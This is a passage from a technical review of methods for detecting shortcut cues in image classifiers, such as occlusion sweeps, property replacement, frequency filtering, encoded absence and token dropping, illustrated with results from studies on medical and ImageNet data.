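All four gradient-based methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the investigator knew what to look for. The known-cue scores were 0.13 to 0.21 for bone age, 0.13 to 0.31 for knees, and 0.29 to 0.35 for dogs. The false-alarm scores were higher, from 0.33 to 0.73. By these scores, the faulty network's map resembled the sound network's map more than the correct answer.

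Another table in the same paper gives very different values for what appears to be the same comparison on the bone-age images:

| Source of the values | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison across datasets | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Separate table for bone age | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

The corresponding tables agree much more closely for the tag. The paper's text supports the low values for blur, but the tables for blur differ enough that the exact size of the failure is uncertain.

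Clark and colleagues obtained a similar result with brightness, another property that affects the whole image. They trained a network on pictures in which vehicles tended to be lighter than animals. Its AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when brightness no longer indicated the class. The maps gave the brightness channel about the same share of attribution whether or not the network had learned this shortcut. Such a cue isn't confined to one region, so even a correct map may not show what to delete.

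### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly assigned participants either to a group that knew about possible spurious signals or to a blinded group that did not.

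Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, TCAV scores, or only the classifier's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user supplies.

The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a result that the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Explanation | Sound network, blinded | Sound network, informed | Faulty network, blinded | Faulty network, informed |
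|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led blinded participants to conclusively reject the faulty network. Even among informed participants, only those given TCAV rejected it. TCAV could help because someone had already supplied the spurious signal as a concept to test, which is impossible when the cue is unknown.

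The SmoothGrad maps seem to have raised some doubt about the faulty network, but not enough for participants to reject it. Blinded participants who saw only predictions gave the faulty network a median rating of 4. Those who saw the maps gave it a 3 but gave the sound network a 4, so general caution does not explain the lower rating. Influential images lowered the rating of both networks to 3, which looks more like general caution. A median of 3 would probably not stop a hospital from deploying a faulty classifier.

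### Results by condition

The table sorts the main results by whether a person can easily see the cue, whether the inspected images contain it, and whether the investigator knows about it. A dash means the reported results do not separate images with and without the cue.

| Cue easy to see? | In the inspected images? | Investigator told? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Maps often mark the cue, but many also mark it when the network does not rely on it |
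| Yes | No | Yes | Grad-CAM peaked at the square's empty position in 92% of images, and gradient maps in 56% |
| Yes | No | No | Three of four methods gave dissimilar maps for faulty and sound networks, but nobody tested whether an investigator would notice |
| Yes | – | No | Participants with SmoothGrad lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, but did not reject the network |
| No (blur) | Yes | Yes | Known-cue scores were only 0.13 to 0.35 |
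| No (blur) | No | No | Three of four methods again gave dissimilar maps, at 0.22 to 0.38 |

Direct evidence is scarcest for the ordinary audit, in which the cue is visible but the investigator does not know that it matters. Most of the experiments used the cue's location or name to score the maps, and an auditor would not have that information. Participants in the user study did not have it either, but they gave an overall rating, and the study did not measure whether they could find the cue.

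None of these planted-cue tests used a sliding occluder, so the failures of gradient-based maps don't directly apply to it. If a network's output does not depend on a watermark, covering the watermark should not change the score, however bright the watermark is. A sliding occluder should therefore avoid the kind of false alarm that Clark and colleagues found, except where the fill itself affects the network. The tag results from Sun and colleagues are consistent with this, since their version of SHAP also covers parts of the image.

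A sweep is likely to do worse when the cue is absent from the image. If the corner has no white square, covering it with grey may not change the score. A white occluder could imitate the square and change the prediction to "automobile", but the investigator would choose white only by luck.

### Testing the procedure before the audit

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run": before analysing the real model, developers should train models that are certain to use a known feature and check that their methods find it. For a deletion audit, the trial should cover the whole procedure, including the sweep, the mask and the fill:

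1. Plant a cue in one class and train a network with the same architecture as the audited one.
2. Confirm that the network relies on the cue, using the spurious score or reassigned labels.
3. Train a second network with the cue equally common in every class, and check that adding or removing it has little effect on the output.
4. Make deletion masks for both networks without using the cue's location.
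5. Count how often the masks cover the cue, and ask someone who doesn't know about it to describe what they see.

The second network is essential. Suppose the mask covers the tag for 90% of networks that rely on it and 60% of networks that do not. If the two kinds of network are equally common, finding that the mask covers the tag raises the probability that the network relies on the tag only from 50% to 60%, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the mask covered the tag for only 5% of networks that do not rely on it, the probability would rise to about 95%.

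The planted cues should vary in size, position, visibility and frequency. Finding a large tag that always appears in the same corner is weak evidence that the procedure would find a faint mark whose position varies or that appears in only a few images.

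## Cues that deleting a region does not reveal

A procedure that finds every planted tag can still miss a cue that has no small, separate location. The cue may cover the whole image, be the absence of a feature, share its pixels with legitimate evidence, or lose its location as the network processes the image.

### Cues in every pixel

Suppose scans from one hospital have a slight colour cast, and a classifier treats the cast as evidence of disease. The cast adds 4 points to the margin for "disease", spread equally over all pixels. Everything else in the image subtracts 1 point, so the margin is 3. A mask covering 3% of the image removes 3% of the cast's contribution, or 0.12 points, and the prediction stays the same. The mask would have to cover more than 75% of the image to flip the prediction by removing the cast alone. If a tag in one corner supplied the 4 points instead, a 3% mask covering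 the tag would lower the margin to −1.

Even 0.12 points may be too high. A classifier that estimates a tint or noise level by averaging over pixels loses little precision when 3% of them are deleted. If the pixels vary independently, the standard error of its estimate grows by about 1.5% (a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.97}$).

Some of these cues, such as camera traces, can be detected from a small part of an image. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) masked the central 95% of each photograph, leaving a frame about three pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. They tried to identify the camera's manufacturer from existing networks' features. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy exceeded 20% for every network trained to match images with captions, and 30% for some. These accuracies are low, but the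 mask covered 19 times the area that a 5% deletion budget allows.

Medical scans can contain a much stronger signal of this kind. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally consider impossible from a scan. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from sources not used in training. Removing any one cell of a 3×3 grid (11% of the image) made little difference, and in most cases the networks performed almost as well on a single cell as on the whole image.

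When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that attribution maps highlighted, the AUROC for predicting race fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The highlighted regions therefore contained part of the signal, but nobody could identify it. *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that a team including four radiologists looked at a sample of maps for mammograms and saw no pattern that could explain the predictions. Age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUROC of only about 0.65.

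These networks detected race because they were trained on race labels. The results show that a widespread signal for race exists, but not whether a network trained to detect disease uses it.

A cue spread across the image typically gives a flat map and a deletion mask that does no more damage than random masks of the same shape. A sound classifier with plenty of evidence can produce the same results, so they are suspicious mainly when there is another sign of a problem, such as a large drop in accuracy at a new hospital.

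### Replacing a whole property

If the cue is present throughout the image, the investigator has to change the whole image. Gu and Shi suggest this for backgrounds and colour channels, and it also works for other properties.

| Suspected property | Replacement | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Colour cast | Give every image the same average colour | Overall redness or darkness that is real evidence |
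| Any use of colour | Convert the images to grey | Boundaries between areas that differ only in colour |
| Compression | Save every image again with the same settings | Old compression traces partly remain, and new ones appear |
| Scanner noise or fine texture | Smooth the images | Edges and small details |
| Background | Use the background of an image from another class | Seams and lighting around the object |

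Converting skin photographs to grey is an imprecise test because it removes violet surgical ink but also the colours that doctors use to judge a mole. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports that grey images substantially lowered accuracy on most of the medical datasets tested. That result does not indicate a shortcut, because colour is legitimate evidence in skin photographs and stained tissue. Matching only the average colour is a narrower test because it keeps the colour differences within each image.

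Burgert and colleagues also measured how much each filter damages properties it should leave unchanged. The table shows their scores for texture and shape after filtering, where 1 means no change. A bilateral filter smooths an image and is designed to preserve strong edges.

| Filter | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
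| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Shuffling the squares of a 6×6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |

None of the smoothing filters removes only texture, which affects a long-running dispute over whether convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after bilateral filtering but only 28% after the 6×6 shuffle, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. However, they acknowledge that the bilateral filter left about half of the texture in place and that the shuffle added artificial seams. An auditor should therefore report "accuracy fell by 12 points after this filter" and be more cautious about writing "the network relies on texture".

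Swapping a property between classes can do less damage than removing it, because each altered image still looks like an ordinary one. Ramos and colleagues did this with compression, classifying each test image by the most similar training images. In one run, the training images of the correct class had the same compression setting as the test image, and all others had a different setting. In another run, they reversed the arrangement. The effect of compression is

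$$\Delta_p = \big|A_{\text{same setting as correct class}} - A_{\text{same setting as other classes}}\big|$$

where $A$ is accuracy. A network whose features ignore compression scores zero. For a finished classifier, a simpler version is to save images of one class with the settings typical of another and count how many predictions move to that other class.

Stojnić and colleagues applied the same measure to networks trained with generated images, which were all saved at one high-quality setting. These networks still scored 2.0 points for compression and 6.1 for resizing, similar to a network trained on real photographs. Generators may therefore reproduce the traces in their own training data, so inpainting may not remove them.

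A positive result can also point to the wrong property. When Stojnić and colleagues linked only compression to the class, resizing and the camera's manufacturer also became easier to predict from the networks' features. So sensitivity to resizing may be a side effect of a compression shortcut.

### Filtering frequencies

An image can also be written as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form fine detail. Filtering can remove a chosen band of frequencies from the whole image at once.

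Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class:

1. Divide the frequencies into large blocks and draw many random selections containing 60% of the blocks.
2. Filter training images to keep only each selection, and record the network's loss for each class.
3. Keep the selections with the lowest loss, divide them into smaller blocks, and repeat.

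After six rounds, about $0.6^6$, or 5%, of the frequencies remain. For ImageNet, the search took 220 hours on one graphics processor.

The strongest case was "window screen". A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary test images of this class and 94% of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network relies predominantly on those frequencies. The higher score after filtering could also mean that the filter makes almost any picture look like a mesh. An investigator can check this by applying the same filter to other classes and counting how many images the network calls "window screen". The search also tests only whether the frequencies are sufficient. To estimate Δ, the investigator has to remove them and keep the rest.

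Classes with frequency shortcuts did better than other classes on ordinary photographs but worse on a set of paintings, cartoons and toys, where the usual textures were missing or different. Such a contrast is a useful sign that a classifier relies on texture, although texture can be legitimate evidence in photographs.

A reference model may not help. An earlier paper from the same group, *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), found that a vision transformer could exploit frequency shortcuts identified in a ResNet-18. If both models learned the cue from the same data, subtracting one Δ from the other hides it.

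Some signals remain in an image after almost any filtering. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on X-rays with the low frequencies removed, and the networks still predicted race well even when people could no longer make out any anatomy. Networks trained on only the low frequencies also did well until the images were severely degraded. As with ROAR, training networks on altered images shows only where the information is.

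### Cues that matter because they are absent

A classifier can also use the fact that something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this encoded absence. Let $C$ be 1 if a concept is present in image $x$ and 0 if it is not. A unit $j$ in layer $l$ encodes the concept's absence if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation:

$$f_j^{(l)}([x, C=1]) < f_j^{(l)}([x, C=0])$$

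A network can build such a unit by giving it a negative connection to a detector for the concept and a positive input from something else.

Suppose many photographs of benign skin lesions contain a coloured patch, and a classifier computes its logit for "malignant" as

$$z_{\text{malignant}} = 2 \times \text{lesion} - 3 \times \text{patch}$$

A malignant photograph without a patch has a lesion value of 1 and a logit of 2. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, integrated gradients attributes 2 to the lesion and 0 to the patch. Covering the empty skin doesn't change the logit either, but adding a patch would lower it to −1. Maps for the malignant class are usually made from malignant images, which here never contain the patch.

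To find an object whose absence serves as a cue, Hesse and colleagues compute the map for a class on images of other classes. On a benign photograph with a patch, the map for "malignant" gives the patch a score of −3. The investigator must keep the sign of each score here too. The method cannot find the object if none of the available images contains it.

Birchfield's maps are a partial exception. They peaked in the empty corner of images without the white square, but a viewer could not tell from the peak what was missing there.

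Encoded absence also occurs in ordinary ImageNet networks. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in a late layer and pasted a 48×48 patch into a random corner. In a ResNet-50, a random patch lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16. When they instead used patches that activated the unit least, the average fell to 0.03. Many such absences are legitimate cues. For example, a unit that responds to one dog breed may respond less when the image contains the snout of a similar breed, which helps distinguish the two.

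They then tested whether a correction that ignores a cue's absence leaves the shortcut in place. In their training set, every benign photograph had a coloured patch and no malignant photograph did. They trained one network without any correction. For a second, they penalised the patch's attribution for the correct class, which discourages the network from using the patch's presence. For a third, they also penalised the patch's attribution for the other class.

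| Accuracy | No correction | Presence penalty | Presence and absence penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| Benign, without patch | 4% | 66% | 74% |
| Malignant, without patch | 99% | 88% | 88% |
| Malignant, with patch | 0% | 17% | 43% |
| Average with the link inverted | 2% | 41% | 59% |

The last row averages benign photographs without the patch and malignant photographs with it. Penalising both uses of the patch helps. On photographs with no patches, the third network's average accuracy was 81%, the same as a network trained without the shortcut. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias.

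That conclusion is too strong. Adding the patch still lowered the third network's accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%. Some of this drop may come from the patch disturbing the image. Testing the network trained without the shortcut on images with patches would have measured that effect, but the paper doesn't report that result.

In a two-class audit, scoring by the margin gives some of the same protection, because the margin also reflects changes in the other class's logit. With many classes, the margin includes only the highest of the other logits. Mapping every class instead would require 1,000 maps per image for ImageNet. To save time, Hesse and colleagues suggest first searching for image patches that strongly lower a unit's activation, then mapping only images that contain similar patches.

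Negative scores can also be noise. The direct check is to paste the suspected object into images of the class and see whether the class score falls more than it does with an unrelated object of the same size.

### Shortcuts in the same pixels as legitimate evidence

Age and sex affect the anatomy that doctors examine, and Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier networks that predicted both from medical images. A disease classifier may therefore find a shortcut and legitimate evidence in the same organ. Suppose most of the diseased patients in the training data were men, and the heart region adds 2 points to the disease score for signs of disease and 1 point for looking like a man's heart. Deleting the heart removes 3 points, but it would also remove 3 points if they all came from signs of disease, so no mask can distinguish the two explanations.

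An investigator can test for overlap between the cue and the clinical evidence by predicting the attribute from the clinical region alone and from the rest of the image. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* did this with magnetic resonance images of the heart. Networks still predicted race accurately when the heart was removed, but were less accurate when the image showed little besides the heart. Most of the signal for race in these images lay outside the heart, and Grad-CAM gave high scores to fat under the skin and to image artefacts.

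Gichoya and colleagues found that networks identified race in chest X-rays more accurately from the area outside the lungs than from the lungs, and most accurately from the whole image. They infer that the networks combined information from both areas. Masking the lungs would remove part of the information about race, along with the evidence of lung disease.

When the suspected cue and the disease overlap in the image, comparing detection rates between groups of patients is more useful than comparing pixels. If the classifier detects 90% of diseased men but only 70% of diseased women, it may be treating male anatomy as evidence of disease. The gap could also arise because the disease is milder or harder to see in the women tested, so the groups should be matched for severity. Like OSCAR, this comparison needs a record of the suspected attribute.

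### Cues that spread inside the network

A tag can occupy a small area of the image without staying in one place inside the network. Convolutions mix each position with its neighbours, and a transformer can move information between any two patches. Wang and Lu measured when a cue's original position stops controlling its effect:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and on a matched image without the cue.
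2. At one layer, take the features at the cue's position from the second run and put them into the first.
3. Let the first run continue to the output, and record the class logit.
4. Repeat the test separately at each layer.

If $z(x)$ is the original logit, $z(x^{\setminus q})$ is the logit without the cue, and $z_l$ is the logit after the replacement at layer $l$, the withdrawability is

$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x^{\setminus q})}$$

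Suppose removing the cue from the image lowers the logit from 6 to 2. If replacing the features at an early layer lowers it to 3, then $W_l = 3/4 = 0.75$. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 5.6, then $W_l = 0.1$.

Wang and Lu also calculated locality, the share of the total difference between the two runs' features that lies at the cue's original position. They call it lock-in when withdrawability is 0.2 or less at three layers in a row.

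| Images | Network | Locality fell first | Lock-in occurred | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 61% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 62% |

In most cases, the cue's effect had already spread beyond its original position at layers where replacing the features there still worked. Somewhat past the middle of the network, the replacement largely stopped working. This is partly because the standard transformer design predicts the class from a separate class token, so replacing the image tokens after the last layer cannot change the output.

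Deleting the right pixels removes a cue before it can spread. The paper's subtitle states that classifiers keep using cues after their removal, which could suggest that deleting pixels fails, but the experiment does not show this. It uses removal of the cue from the input as the baseline in the denominator of $W_l$, which defines the full effect that a later replacement should reproduce.

Wang and Lu report worse results for input removal than for their correction, which rebuilds features at a layer chosen for each image. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 85.7% with input removal and 93.8% with the correction. But the correction was trained partly on the correct class labels, so its advantage may come from better classification as well as better removal. They also report that input removal left a 36% residual difference from the cue-free prediction. This residual would be zero if the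 edited image and the cue-free reference were identical, so it probably reflects a difference between the two edits.

The findings matter more for audits that delete features inside the network. Deleting late features at a tag's position may have little effect even if the classifier depends heavily on the tag. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, which is deeper than the median lock-in depth for both ResNets. Wang and Lu did not test Grad-CAM, and a map from a late layer can still peak in the right place. But a weak score at one position on such a map is poor evidence that the pixels there don't matter. Covering those pixels in the original image is a better test.

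## Confirming that a flagged region is a shortcut

Even after a region passes every control, the investigator may know only where it is in the image. Before reporting a shortcut, the investigator has to say what the region contains and test that claim separately.

### From a region to a claim

The investigator can proceed as follows:

1. Crop the highlighted area out of several dozen images and describe what recurs.
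2. State the suspected cue as a claim that could be false, such as "a source tag in the bottom left corner raises the score for 'horse'".
3. Count how often the cue occurs in each class of the training data.
4. Remove the cue from images that have it and record the predictions.
5. Add the cue to images of other classes and count how many predictions switch to the suspected class.

Step 3 checks whether learning the cue would have helped the classifier predict the labels in the data. Suppose there are ten classes of 500 pictures each, and the tag appears in 100 horse pictures and in 5 of the other 4,500. Then 95% of tagged pictures show a horse, compared with 10% of all pictures. If the tag were equally common in every class, it would not help predict the label, and the map might be highlighting the tag only because of its sharp edges.

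Steps 4 and 5 need different images from the ones that suggested the cue, for the same reason that a deletion mask does. They also need clean edits, which are easiest to make when the images are composites, as in Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Wang and Lu edited those images by keeping the bird or car fixed and replacing only the shortcut. Ordinary photographs have to be edited by cropping, painting or pasting.

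### Why adding the cue is stronger evidence

Deleting an influential region should lower accuracy whatever the region contains, and the fill may cause part of the drop. Adding the cue tests a more specific prediction. If the claim about the tag is right, the classifier should label tagged cars "horse" rather than just any wrong class. These pictures contain no horse, so the loss of legitimate evidence for a horse cannot explain the switch. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw this switch when they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, and the spurious score measures the same kind of switch over many images.

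The pasted object also covers part of the picture and may leave a visible seam, so the test needs a control. If the classifier labels 120 of 200 car pictures "horse" with the tag, and 6 with a blank label of the same size in the same place, the tag's content accounts for a difference of 57 percentage points. A pasted horse's head would pass the test too, so the investigator still has to judge whether the cue is legitimate.

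Adding the cue can also miss a shortcut. The table shows when a classifier would answer "horse", depending on what it requires.

| What the classifier requires | Horse and tag | Horse only | Tag only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The horse | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The tag | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Either one | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | No | No | No |

One test removes the tag from a horse picture, and another adds it to a picture without a horse. If either the horse or the tag is enough for the classifier to label a picture "horse", only adding the tag changes the label and reveals the shortcut. If the classifier needs both, only removing the tag changes the label.

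A study of tennis rackets comes close to the case in the last row. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) studied a network trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with outlined objects. When they covered the people in pictures that showed both a person and a racket, the network's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time. Some of that change may have come from the grey boxes they used to cover the people. But the network also did worse without people in unedited photographs, detecting 86.6% of rackets when people were present and 41.2% when they were not. In pictures without a racket, the presence of people raised the false detection rate by only 0.5 percentage points.

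A gradient map of one picture of a racket suggested that the network did not rely on the person in it. But the network failed to detect the racket when the person was hidden, and still predicted a racket when only the racket was hidden. Plumb and colleagues measure how often hiding one object changes the prediction about another, then rank all pairs of objects, which avoids inspecting maps one by one. Their method requires outlines of all the objects, so it can't find a cue that nobody has outlined.

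They also warn against retraining on the edited images alone, because if every picture with a grey box contains a racket, the box becomes a new shortcut. They therefore balance the edits between pictures with and without rackets and measure the result on unedited photographs.

When the cue and the object point to different classes, accuracy alone doesn't show which one the classifier followed. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) adds textures to images and reports how often the classifier names the object's class and how often it names the texture's class when the two conflict. If accuracy falls to 50%, naming the texture's class 45% of the time suggests reliance on the texture, while naming it 5% of the time suggests general confusion. The paper also tests images with either the texture or the object suppressed.

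### The leopard border

*Seeing Why* (Tongloy and Jomtarak, 2026) shows how much investigators can learn by removing a flagged region. Tongloy and Jomtarak trained classifiers for quantum and optical hardware on ten classes from Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. They reduced the photographs to 32×32 pixels and used 2,644 for training and 300 for testing.

Their maps are exact for this type of model. The classifier acts linearly on the encoded picture until the final measurement, so each class's probability depends only on single encoded values and pairs of them. Let $f$ be the amount by which the probability exceeds the level expected with no information, weighted by the signal strength of the part that remains. The evidence from a block of pixels $S$ is then

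$$E_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(f(\text{all}) - f(\text{all except } S)\big) + f(S \text{ alone})\Big]$$

The block's evidence is the average of the results of a deletion test and a test that keeps only the block. If $f$ is 5 for the whole picture, 1 without the block and 2 for the block alone, the block's evidence is 3. The same calculation gives 2 for the rest of the picture, and the two values add up to 5. Ordinary convolutional networks do not have this simple form. Tongloy and Jomtarak point out that a division that adds up exactly is not the only one possible and does not prove a cause.

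For one simulated quantum classifier, the evidence for "leopard" lay along the top edge of the picture. A border ring two pixels wide, covering 23% of the area, contained a median of 89% of the net evidence. Net evidence can exaggerate a region's share because positive and negative scores cancel. For example, if the ring contributes +0.8 and the interior contributes +0.5 and −0.4, the ring's share is also 89%, even though the interior matters a good deal.

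The cause was a dark top row in the leopard pictures, with a mean brightness of 50, compared with 88 one row lower and 150 for the other classes. When Tongloy and Jomtarak replaced the ring with each picture's mean colour, accuracy on leopards fell to 10%, and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%.

The network gave about 45 fewer correct answers on the 300 test pictures. Only 30 of these were leopards, and the network still recognised 3 of them, so leopards can account for at most 27 of the lost correct answers. The other classes must account for at least about 18. Either those classes also used something in the ring, or the blank border disturbed the network. Replacing only the top row, which is 3.1% of the picture, would have been a more specific test.

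The training pictures give better evidence that the border mattered mainly for leopards. The leopard pictures in that set had the same dark row, and the ring accounted for a median of 0.98 of the net evidence for "leopard". The next highest class, hawksbill turtles, had 0.45.

Tongloy and Jomtarak then trimmed 4% from every side of the original pictures and retrained the network. The ring's share of the leopard evidence fell to 0.17, below its share of the area, and the evidence moved to the leopards' bodies and legs. They also added random crops when retraining, so the trim may not explain the whole change.

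They noticed the shortcut in maps of test pictures, chose the trim on that basis, and then tested the retrained network on the same pictures. They therefore call their results on the trimmed pictures exploratory. The check on training pictures supports the diagnosis, but an independent test of the fix would require new photographs.

The removal, the brightness figures and the retraining are strong evidence that the network relied on the border. The most direct further test would be to copy the dark frame onto pictures of the other nine classes and count how many the original network classifies as "leopard".

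### Salient ImageNet

Checking one class by hand is manageable, but ImageNet has 1,000. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) divided the work between paid online workers and a robust network, which is trained to classify images correctly despite small changes designed to cause errors. Single neurons in such a network often respond to things that people can recognise, such as water or wires.

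For class $i$, they scored each neuron $j$ in the layer before the output by its average contribution to the class:

$$\text{importance}_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the neuron's mean activation on images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is its weight in the class's logit. They took the five highest-scoring neurons for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 labelling tasks. In each task, five workers judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of the activation, and versions of the images altered to activate it further.

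Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features, from 93 classes, to be outside the main object. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five features to be outside it. Singla and Feizi then used the heatmaps to mark each feature on 65 images. To check this step, they asked workers to compare the images with the highest activations among the 65 to those with the lowest. In 95% of cases, most workers agreed that both sets of heatmaps highlighted the same thing.

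The test of an ordinary ResNet-50 added noise to the marked areas, because black patches would have been unlike its training images. The network classified 95.4% of the "drake" images correctly. Noise on areas such as the surrounding water lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This comparison favours finding a difference, because one such pair among a class's several features is enough.

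The noise leaves most of the content visible, so these drops measure sensitivity to damage in an area more than the effect of removing a cue. They also don't show whether the network would predict "drake" from water without a duck.

### Images with the cue but without the object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the class prediction when the object is absent. To test for this, they looked for real photographs that had the cue but not the object, rather than pasting cues into pictures.

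They began with a robust network too, but used combinations of neurons. For each class, principal component analysis found the main ways in which the training images differ in their contributions to the logit. The logit can then be written as

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$. One component for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the class's training images. Because the components vary independently across those images, they tend to pick out different groups of pictures, whereas the five top neurons for a class may all respond to similar ones.

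The rest of the procedure ran as follows:

1. For each of the 128 components with the most variation, they started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase the component's contribution.
2. They kept the ten components whose altered images the network assigned to the class with the most confidence.
3. One researcher looked at these images, five training images per component and the matching heatmaps, and marked components that showed something other than the object.
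4. A second person checked the marked components, which reduced them from 337 to 322, spread over 230 classes.
5. For selected cues, they ranked the 9 million photographs of the OpenImages collection by the component's contribution and looked for pictures without the object.

Four different networks labelled photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Some of the feeder pictures showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class, but the networks still labelled them "hummingbird". Deleting the feeder from hummingbird pictures could easily miss this shortcut, because the visible bird may be enough for the correct label.

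Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set from 100 of the cues, with 75 images for each. For each class, they used AUROC to measure how well the predicted probability separated real examples of the class from these images. The average was 0.630 for their robust network, 0.850 for a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, and 0.917 for a similar transformer pretrained on a larger set with about 21,000 classes. Some of the cues, including bird feeders, are classes in that larger set.

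These scores do not show how often a feeder causes a mistake in ordinary photographs, because an image entered the test set only if at least two of four chosen networks had already given the wrong answer. Real photographs avoid the seams of pasted objects, but they contain other content, such as the red flowers in many of the images retrieved for the feeder component.

### How much labelling these searches need

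Salient ImageNet required 5,800 judgements to label the features and 800 more to check the heatmaps. If each took a minute, that would be 110 hours for 232 classes. In the search by Neuhaus and colleagues, one expert needed about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000, not counting the second person's check. Confirming the shortcuts took more work than finding them because two people had to approve each of the 7,500 test images.

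An occlusion audit of ImageNet with 50 images per class, a 32-pixel occluder and a stride of 16 would take 8.5 million model runs, or 2.4 hours at 1,000 images a second. A person would need another 12.5 hours to look at the highlighted crops for 45 seconds per class. The human effort is similar to that of the expert search, and suspected cues from either method would still need to be confirmed.

The sweep tests the audited classifier itself, whereas cues found through a robust network still need to be checked on that classifier, although many carry over. Neurons and components make inspection easier because they group images that share a feature. In the sweep, a feeder present in 15% of hummingbird pictures would appear in only seven or eight of 50, and the strongest crop in those pictures might still show the bird.

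### Dropping tokens in vision transformers

If the dataset already records where the object is, a program can do part of the inspection. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, dropped each of a transformer's 196 image tokens in turn and recorded the absolute change $z_k$ in the probability of the correct class. They then compared the most influential token outside the object's bounding box with the most influential one inside it:

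$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k\ \text{outside}} z_k}{\max_{k\ \text{inside}} z_k}$$

A value above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the box. A second index, A-TSI, compares the average influence of tokens outside the box with that of tokens inside it.

They used ImageNet's validation images to test three transformers that had the same architecture but were trained differently, leaving out 11,221 images whose boxes covered more than 160 tokens. High scores pointed to watermarks in some images. Among images that all three models classified correctly, space bar, puck and ping-pong ball were the three classes with the highest average M-TSI for every model. Space bar was also one of the classes for which Singla and Feizi's workers placed all five features outside the object, so two quite different methods gave consistent results for that class.

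A high score can also result from an inaccurate box. In one picture of a rapeseed field, the box contained only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counted as background. Kang and colleagues found this and other labelling problems when they reviewed several hundred high-scoring images.

M-TSI is also harder to interpret when the object is small. For the ordinarily trained transformer, the mean M-TSI was 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 tokens and 0.51 when it covered 121 to 160, while A-TSI rose from 0.37 to 0.64. Kang and colleagues take the higher M-TSI for small objects as a sign that models rely more on context, but chance may explain part of the difference. A box of 20 tokens leaves 176 outside, almost nine times as many, so noise is more likely to produce a high maximum outside the box than inside it.

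The index is therefore most useful for choosing which images to inspect. Because $z_k$ is an absolute value, it doesn't show the direction of a token's influence. Like an ordinary sweep, the method can also miss redundant cues.

### MaskTune: masking without naming the cue

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, try to reduce reliance on shortcuts without identifying them. Their method deletes whatever mattered most to a trained network and makes the network learn from the rest:

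1. Train the network as usual.
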